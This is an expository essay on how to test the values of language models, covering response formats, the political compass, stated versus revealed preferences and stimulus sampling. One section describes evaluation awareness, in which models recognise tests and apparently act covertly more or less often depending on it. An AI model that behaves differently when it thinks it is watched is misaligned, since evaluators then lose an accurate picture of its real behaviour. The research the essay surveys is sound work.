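Khan and colleagues tested how much the choice of dimensions matters. They had models answer the survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped countries with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then every smaller combination. To compare the groupings, they used an index that is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

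With few dimensions, the index was close to the value expected by chance. It rose above 0.8 only when the researchers included many more. Some of that rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions contain most of the same data as all six. The result also depended on which dimensions they included. Uncertainty avoidance brought the groupings of models based on some of the dimensions closer to the grouping based on all six, while long-term orientation moved them further away.

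The real scores of the 65 countries were about as hard to extrapolate as the models' scores. A nation's attitude to hierarchy is a poor guide to its attitude to leisure, so a tester who knew a country's scores on only two dimensions couldn't reliably identify its culture either. Since extrapolation is also unreliable for human cultures, its failure for models is not evidence that they are unusually incoherent.

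The ranking of countries also depends on the formula used to measure how closely models match them. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer the same 24 questions as average people from 20 countries. The models' answers were closest to the real scores for India. But the models gave fairly similar, middling answers for every country, and India's real scores are near the global average. The team therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. On this measure, the United States came first with 1.99, Germany second with 1.13, and India scored 1.02.

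The correction is reasonable, but it favours unusual countries. If the models make equal errors on two countries, the one further from the average scores higher. The models did better on power distance and uncertainty avoidance than on masculinity, individualism and indulgence. A survey that left out the last three would make the models look better at representing cultures.

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues used the opinion survey again and told the models to answer as people from each country. The average distance between a model's answers and the country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. Software that optimised the prompt on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times. Even with this prompt, a model imitating a country was, on average, further from that country's answers than another country was. Part of the gap may come from comparing single answers with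 national figures that summarise many people, since such summaries tend to be close together.

### Leaving out "no preference"

Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had the model compare all pairs of the 11 countries in the original exchange-rate study, once on a four-point scale that forced a preference and once on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

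The forced answers weren't necessarily random. A model could rate all lives as equal when given that option and still consistently favor one side when it has to choose, which would matter if someone used the model to make such choices. But a claim about how GPT-4o values lives needs to hold in both formats, and this one holds only when the model can't answer that the lives are equal.

### The political compass

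The best-known warning about response formats concerns the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or not, but can't choose a neutral answer. The test places them on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

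In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant of their ten models gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides.

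The wording used to force an answer also affected whether models gave one. Some prompts added that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with the forceful prompts, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models answered a plain instruction but stopped when the prompt mentioned these consequences.

The team then tried ten wordings of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but each one's position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

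Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and other open-ended texts that took a clear position. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes moved the models to the right.

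Models' tendency to disagree in open-ended texts may explain much of this. Human reviewers classed 79% of a sample of these texts as disagreement and 16% as agreement. A model that switches from agreeing to disagreeing appears more right-wing on left-wing statements and more left-wing on right-wing ones, so its apparent political shift depends on which statements it had agreed with before.

These models are long out of date, but the problem is not, as the forced voting advice from GPT and Grok in 2026 showed.

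### Short answers and long ones

Even without multiple-choice options, a model's apparent values can depend on how much it writes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared models' choices in everyday dilemmas with their longer answers. For the longer answers, small open models from five families had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled each argument with values from a list of 301, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

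The values inferred from choices correlated weakly with those inferred from arguments. Training the models as assistants strengthened the correlation only modestly. The number of arguments also affected the rankings, with those from 10 and 20 arguments more similar to each other than to the ranking from 5.

A weak correlation can also come from noisy measurement. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between them is

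observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

If two measures each had a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same values. Both measures in the study could be noisy, because one choice counts for several values and GPT-4o may mislabel arguments. The OLMo models, whose arguments were the least consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, also had a weak correlation between formats. The study therefore shows that a tester can't use one of these scores to predict the other, but it doesn't show that the models' values change with the length of their answers.

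Consistency also depended on the topic, with repeated long answers agreeing more on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology. Similarly, in the study of preference ladders, coherence seemed to vary between categories of outcomes.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which they show through their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

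How well a model's choices between abstract values match its decisions in dilemmas depends on the answers it is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to decide 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflict. They ranked the values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about pairs of values.

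The rise makes sense because forcing a model to choose between two values it barely distinguishes adds noise to the ranking. Removing those choices leaves the stronger preferences, which are more likely to appear in the dilemmas too. Models with higher general ability also showed closer agreement in this set-up.

When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Some chose a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma, and Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. The low correlations therefore reflect how few decisions remained and are weak evidence that the models contradicted their principles.

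### Offering a model what it prefers

The dilemmas in these studies are still questions about imaginary situations. Some researchers have looked at whether a model's preferences affect what it does in another task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the reward is something they prefer.

They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then, for a competition, they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models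 compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
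| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first row has a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but not one nearly as large as that of a plea for more effort. The preferred outcome showed a clear benefit in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea showed one in 25. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

The choice of outcomes may explain part of the null result. Three of the four sets concerned lives saved, so even the less preferred outcomes were usually good. A volunteer who would rather save 1,000 people than 60 pandas might still write the best possible essay for the pandas. But it is harder to explain this way why the models wrote no better for 1,000 human lives than in a competition that funded nothing. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, so the models weren't ignoring the promise.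 They may have been responding to cues their training had taught them to avoid.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence of preferences that affect behaviour elsewhere. They didn't test the most advanced models, and the only behaviour they studied was the quality of a text. According to their summary, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences did predict donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

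Economic games give another partial result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to separate preference questions to predict the results of the last round of several games, where the models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned. Errors for its partner's earnings and for the environment varied by game and model.

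### When stated liking does predict behaviour

The best evidence that some preferences carry over comes from tasks where the model is supposed to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user visiting Los Angeles with friends asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

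Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model often read the time before deciding which option an even or odd number would stand for. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting.

The ratings may partly reflect what the models think is good for the user, since the two were highly correlated. Betley and colleagues found that the models' own ratings usually predicted the picks better, but could not rule out this explanation.

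They also measured persistence by asking each model to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counting its attempts before it gave up. Models tried more times for recipients they rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower correlations are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

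These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because picking an activity and writing a better essay are different behaviours. The ratings also covered the same activities and recipients as the later tasks. In people, too, an intention to do a particular thing predicts behaviour much better than a broad personality trait does. A preference between outcomes may predict a choice between those outcomes without predicting how hard a model works for them.

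### When an item looks like a test

A value test could cover every relevant topic and still mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

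Recent models are better at telling when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison in which the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without prompting in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. A tester who searched the replies for the word "test" would therefore have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

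Researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. For every model, the best classifier had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would give a random test prompt a higher "test" score than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the models may not use it when they answer.

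There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about a possible test in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Most of this research concerns safety tests, so the effect on value questionnaires is less certain. But a request to choose between a parrot and a legal reform by typing A or B is very unlike ordinary use, so a model may recognise it as a test.

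Suppose a model gives a cautious answer 90% of the time when it recognises that it is being tested and 60% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the items as tests, it will score 75%, but users would get cautious answers only 60% of the time. Adding more items of the same kind would not close this gap. Items drawn from real use may reduce it, if nothing else in the set-up reveals the test.

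### Values that depend on the situation

A model may still have values even if its answers vary between formats and topics. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers of 106 models varied around fairly stable averages. They argue that this variation comes from the model's training, the context and its reasoning rather than from random noise. Across 625 scenarios, about half of the 21 models they describe in detail varied less in their values than the population of any country in their data.

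The comparison with countries is weaker than it sounds, because a country contains thousands of different people and each set of answers came from a single model. A model's average can also be stable even when its answers to particular questions are not. The average may predict the model's average over another large set of similar scenarios, but not its answer to any one of them.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that "depends" can be a valid answer to a complex moral question. Someone may think that a doctor must tell a patient the truth, but that a guest may praise a bad dinner. This person has good reason to say "it depends" when asked whether honesty matters more than kindness. A forced ranking of the two values would predict the person's behaviour badly in at least one of these situations.

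A tester can check whether a model's answers depend consistently on the situation by trying new items of each kind. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness in 95% of medical cases and 20% of social ones. The average of 57.5% describes neither kind of case, but if the two rates hold for new medical and social cases, the model's answers follow a rule that takes the situation into account. Such a rule can't justify answers that change when the tester reverses the order of the options, because the order has nothing to do with honesty or kindness.

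Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested between having one stable character and taking on any character a prompt elicits. The models took the same position on some political statements under every wording, but reversed their position on others after a small change. The researchers therefore recommend describing a model's values in a particular setting rather than in general.

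## How should the items of a value test be chosen and reported?

If a model's apparent values depend on the setting, a tester has to decide which settings she wants to draw conclusions about before she collects any items. To learn what users get from a chatbot, she needs items that resemble everyday requests. To learn how badly a model might behave, she needs rare, high-stakes situations, such as a user who is planning to hurt someone. To test two explanations of a model's behaviour against each other, she needs situations in which they predict different answers, even if those situations are rare.

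### Which world should the items represent?

Brunswik told researchers to sample the situations to which their results should apply, but the boundaries of that set are often unclear. Hoffrage and Hertwig show in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* that the choice of boundaries can determine the result even when the sampling is random. Austrian students judged which of two American cities had more inhabitants and said how confident they were. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and ten others saw random pairs with more than 400,000.

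| Cities included | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| Over 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

The students were more confident about the bigger cities but got fewer answers right. One reason is that recognising a city's name was a weaker clue to its size among these cities. The groups were tiny, but another forty students, who saw pairs the researcher had put together in other ways, showed a similar gap.

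Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they can't say which population is right. A random sample of Germany's 83 largest cities is a biased sample of both the 500 largest and the ten largest. They suggest practical ways to choose, such as using a population small enough to include in full, like all African states, or counting how often people come across the objects in newspapers and email. A tester of political bias could similarly use every measure on one state's ballot, or count the topics in a large collection of chatbot conversations.

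A narrow population can be better for separating two hypotheses, even if it represents the wider population badly. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a simulation of two rules for guessing which of two German cities is larger. One rule is to choose the city whose name the person recognises, and the other is to choose the city whose name comes to mind faster. Across the 83 largest cities, the rules are about equally accurate and usually give the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one people use. Among the ten largest, people often recognise both names, so the first rule often comes down to a guess. It is right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for the second.

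A tester may want to know whether a model tells the truth because it values honesty or because users usually want the truth. Both explanations predict a truthful answer in most conversations, so she needs the unusual ones in which a user asks for a comforting lie.

### Values in everyday conversations

Real conversations are the obvious source of items for testing a claim about everyday use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. One Claude model removed conversations that needed little judgement, such as questions about the capital of France, which left 308,210. Another Claude model then listed the values expressed in Claude's replies. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the model could list "personal agency".

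The team found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Others were unusually common in particular situations, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Analytical values such as "logical coherence" also came up often, but few of the lists of human values that the team examined include them, so a tester who borrowed a questionnaire written for people would probably have missed them.

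The method needs many conversations, so a developer can't use it as a value test before releasing a model. Claude models judged other Claude models and may have identified helpfulness too often, although human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

Comparing models is harder still, because users decide what to ask and which model to use. In one week, 62.1% of the conversations with Claude 3 Opus required substantial judgement, compared with 43.1% of those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the two models express different values, it may be because people bring them different problems, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same items.

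### Turning real requests into test items

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, built such a set of items from real requests. Röttger had also led the study of the political compass. For IssueBench, the team collected the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations from five datasets and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Opening messages | 1,770,000 |
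| In English and not clearly irrelevant | 408,100 |
| About political issues | 32,100 |
| In a group of at least 15 similar messages | 19,600 |
| Issues taken from the groups | 212 |

The team also picked out 8,700 requests for writing help from the 32,100 political messages. Four graduate students replaced the topic in each usable request with a blank and kept the user's spelling. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as "write me a poeem about". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts.

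The team tested eight models from 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five replies to each prompt. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also sorted every reply, including its own, into five positions, from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate category for refusals. On the neutral versions, GPT-4o mini took the same position in at least half of its replies on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180 issues, that position was for or against.

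These items resemble real use much more closely than a multiple-choice questionnaire does, but they don't reproduce it. The groups of similar messages ranged from 15 to 540 messages, yet each group contributed at most one issue, and every issue counts equally in the results. Nearly 40% of the political messages didn't fit into any group, so issues that few people raised are missing. The team also removed 39 groups of very toxic messages and used only the first message of each conversation.

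Combining every template with every issue is a factorial design. It has the drawback that Brunswik described, because the full set includes requests that few users are likely to make, such as one for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust. But because every issue appears in the same templates, the templates can't be the reason a model favours one issue and opposes another.

The best-known conclusion is based on far fewer items than the size of the dataset suggests. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on only 20 issues, because their source for voters' opinions, a website that polls its visitors, had no matching questions for the rest. The models were closer to Democratic voters on 17 of the 20. Each model wrote 5,000 texts about each issue, so its position on each is well established. But the texts can't show how the models would compare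 with voters on other issues, and the team cautions that the 20 may not represent American politics.

### Reaching rare and dangerous cases

Random samples of everyday use contain very few dangerous cases. Huang and colleagues found undesirable values such as "amorality" and "dominance" in Claude's replies, but most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 31 of 308,210. The study could have missed even rarer behaviour, because its privacy rules removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

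A smaller sample will probably miss such cases. If a situation arises in 0.01% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing even one. A tester would need about half a million conversations to collect 50 examples.

The solution is to *stratify*, which means dividing the population into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model gives harmful advice about conflicts between people. She takes 300 conversations from each of three strata and gets these invented results:

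| Type of conflict | Share of real conversations | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quarrel | 99% | 1% |
| Threats | 0.99% | 10% |
| Planned violence | 0.01% | 40% |

The simple average of the last column is 17%, which greatly exaggerates how often users get harmful advice. To correct this, she multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of real conversations and adds the results:

0.99 × 1% + 0.0099 × 10% + 0.0001 × 40% ≈ 1.1%

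This *reweighting* gives the right figure for everyday use, but that figure barely reflects the most dangerous cases. If the model gave harmful advice in 80% of conversations about planned violence instead of 40%, the overall rate would still round to 1.1%. She therefore has to report the rate for each stratum too. With 300 items in that stratum, the 40% has a standard error of about 3 points, whereas a random sample of 900 conversations would probably have included none about planned violence.

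Finding 300 rare conversations is the hard part. Suppose a program searches a million conversations, of which 100 involve planned violence, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Even if it finds all 100, somebody has to separate them from about 10,000 false alarms. The alternative is to write the items by hand, but then they cover only the dangers the writer thought of, and a model may more easily recognise them as a test.

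### Many items or the right items?

Psychologists disagree about what a set of items is for. Most advice on the subject aims at *external validity*, meaning that a result holds beyond the study, including for items the researcher didn't use. This usually requires many items. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects. It warns that so many stimuli would tire the participants, but a language model that starts a new conversation for each item doesn't get tired.

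In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) want researchers to aim instead for *internal validity*, meaning that the effect has the cause the researcher says it has. In *Stimulus Plots*, a blog post about the article, Simonsohn (2025) argues that psychologists have thought about stimulus selection in the wrong way for at least 60 years. He thinks five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations if the researcher chooses them well. This focus on internal validity is less new than he suggests, because Wells and Windschitl warned in 1999 that a badly chosen stimulus can make researchers mistake the cause of an effect.

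The team's method for choosing stimuli is called Mix-and-Match. It is a form of stratified sampling that follows a fixed procedure, so that others can reproduce the selection, and it comes with a form on which researchers disclose what they did. A tester who suspects that a model rates job applicants differently by ethnicity could apply the idea like this:

1. List the rival explanations. The names may also suggest different social classes, for example.
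2. Divide the possible names into strata that differ on these points, such as names common among richer families and names common among poorer ones.
3. Draw names from every stratum by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Match each name from one ethnic group with a name from the other that suggests the same class and age.
5. Publish the rule, the full list and the names drawn.

If the gap in ratings is about the same for richer and poorer names, class differences can't easily explain it. Eight pairs may be enough to establish a gap. If each pair were equally likely to favour either group, all eight would favour the same group only once in 128 tests.

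Software can draw and match the items. LexOPS's *Introduction* describes a program that selects matched words for psychology experiments. The researcher can set a *random seed*, a number that fixes the program's random choices, so anyone can reproduce and check the selection. Without a seed, the program selects a new set of words each time, which is useful for repeating the study.

A few well-matched pairs of names can show that ethnicity affects a model's ratings, but they can't show how large the effect is across all names, because the tester chose them to rule out other explanations, not to be representative. A claim that a model leans left is about an average over many issues, and ten issues are far too few for that, however carefully someone picks them. Most public claims about models' values are about averages like this.

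### Looking at every item

Simonsohn's other proposal, the *stimulus plot*, is useful with any number of items. It shows the result for each item next to the spread that chance alone would produce. Some spread is normal, just as five people who each toss 20 coins won't all get exactly ten heads.

One of his examples is a 2022 study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone else's secret. It used 20 pairs of short stories, each with an intentional and an unintentional version of the same act. In one pair, Ross either brings illegal drugs to a party or gives in when a friend offers him some. Across all pairs, the average ratings for the two versions were 2.55 and 3.20, a highly significant difference. The plot showed that the difference was significant in only 11 pairs, and that nearly half did not produce the predicted effect.

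The individual stories suggest why. The largest effect came from a story in which John cuts himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get John help rather than to punish a wrong. In the story with the smallest effect, which went in the opposite direction, Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets, hardly an immoral act in either version. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation, but researchers could test them with new stories, and the averages alone would not have suggested them.

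An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In a 2023 study, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or closed poses. They chose Black partners 23% of the time when the partners held one pose and 22% when they held the other, and the researchers concluded that pose had no influence on these choices. But the students chose one particular Black man 47% of the time when his pose was closed and only 13% when it was expansive. Pose had a significant effect for about half of the Black partners, and the effects went in both directions. Simonsohn couldn't work out why the effects differed, because the researchers didn't share the photographs.

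In tests of language models, an average over many issues can also hide differences on a few of them. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between each pair of models on a scale from 0 to 1, and no pair's average over all 212 issues exceeded 0.02. Yet Qwen, a Chinese model, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models leaned negative, and it mostly wrote positively about China's political system.

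### A test from start to finish

Suppose a tester suspects that a model discourages women more than men from leaving a secure job. The figures in this example are invented.

She first writes down her claim that when a user asks in English whether to give up a paid job for something else, the model advises against it more often if the user is a woman. She finds 2,000 such requests in a public collection of chatbot conversations and treats them as her item population. The collection leaves out people who never share their conversations, so she would need a separate argument to extend the claim to them.

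Next she instead sorts the requests by what the user wants to do. Starting a business accounts for 40%, studying for 30%, looking after family for 20% and moving abroad for 10%. She draws ten requests from each group at random and publishes the seed.

She then writes a female and a male version of each of the 40 requests, leaving the rest of the user's wording and spelling unchanged. To indicate their sex, the user states it, mentions being a "mum" or "dad", or signs with a first name. Each request gets a different pair of names so that no single name can produce the result.

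One rival explanation is that the model assumes women and men have different amounts of money to fall back on. To check this, she writes a second version of the ten business requests in which every user has the same savings and a partner with the same salary.

Before running the test, she sets the scoring rules. A judge model will sort the replies into four categories: advising the user to leave the job, advising against it, taking no side, and refusing to answer. Her main measure is the share of all replies that advise against leaving, and she will report the other categories beside it so that readers don't mistake a refusal for approval or disapproval. She removes words such as "mum" from the replies before the judge sees them, and she checks 200 of the judge's decisions herself.

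She runs each of the three wordings 40 times for each sex, giving 120 replies per version and 9,600 in the main test. She alternates the female and male versions, so a change in the model's software during the test would affect both. More requests with fewer repeats would give a more precise average, but she also wants a result for each request. With 120 replies per version, the difference between the sexes on a single request has a standard error of about 6 points.

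| Plan | Advises women against | Advises men against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a business | 52% | 32% | +20 points |
| Study | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Look after family | 30% | 54% | −24 points |
| Move abroad | 44% | 40% | +4 points |
| **Simple average** | **38%** | **38%** | **0** |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the model treats women and men alike. Reweighting by how common each plan is gives 39% for women and 35% for men. That difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance, and the test doesn't support her original claim.

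She learns much more from the plot of the 40 requests. If the user's sex had no effect on any request, the results would typically range from about −14 to +14 points by chance. They range from −45 to +41, with most of the business requests near the top and most of the family requests near the bottom. The model seems to discourage women from starting businesses and men from staying at home. When she states the users' savings and their partners' salaries, the gap on the business requests falls only from 20 points to 18, so assumptions about money explain little of it.

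However, she got this idea from the results, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it. Some pattern is likely to stand out by chance among 40 requests. She therefore writes down the new prediction and runs a resampled replication with 80 different requests. This time the gap is +15 points for businesses and −21 for looking after family. The first gap is somewhat smaller than before, but both are still large and in the predicted direction.

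She can now report that this model discourages women more than men from leaving a job to start a business, and men more than women from leaving a job to look after family. The result applies to requests like those in the collection. It would be wrong to summarize it as "the model is biased against women" or "the model is unbiased".

### What to report

*Sampling*, a textbook chapter on experiments, points out that the titles of articles in leading psychology journals often imply that a result is true in general. Readers can judge how far a value test supports such a title if the report states:

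- the exact claim, and the item population it covers
- where the items came from, how the tester drew them, and how many she excluded at each stage and why
- the number of items in each stratum, and the weights behind any overall figure
- the full text of every item in every wording, with the random seed if there was one
- the model's version, the settings, the dates and the number of repeats
- how the tester counted refusals and unclear answers, and whether she decided this before seeing them
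- who or what judged the replies, and how often people agreed with those judgements
- the result for every item, and a margin of error that includes the variation among items
- which findings the tester predicted, and which she noticed only afterwards
- what happened with new items, or that nobody has tried any
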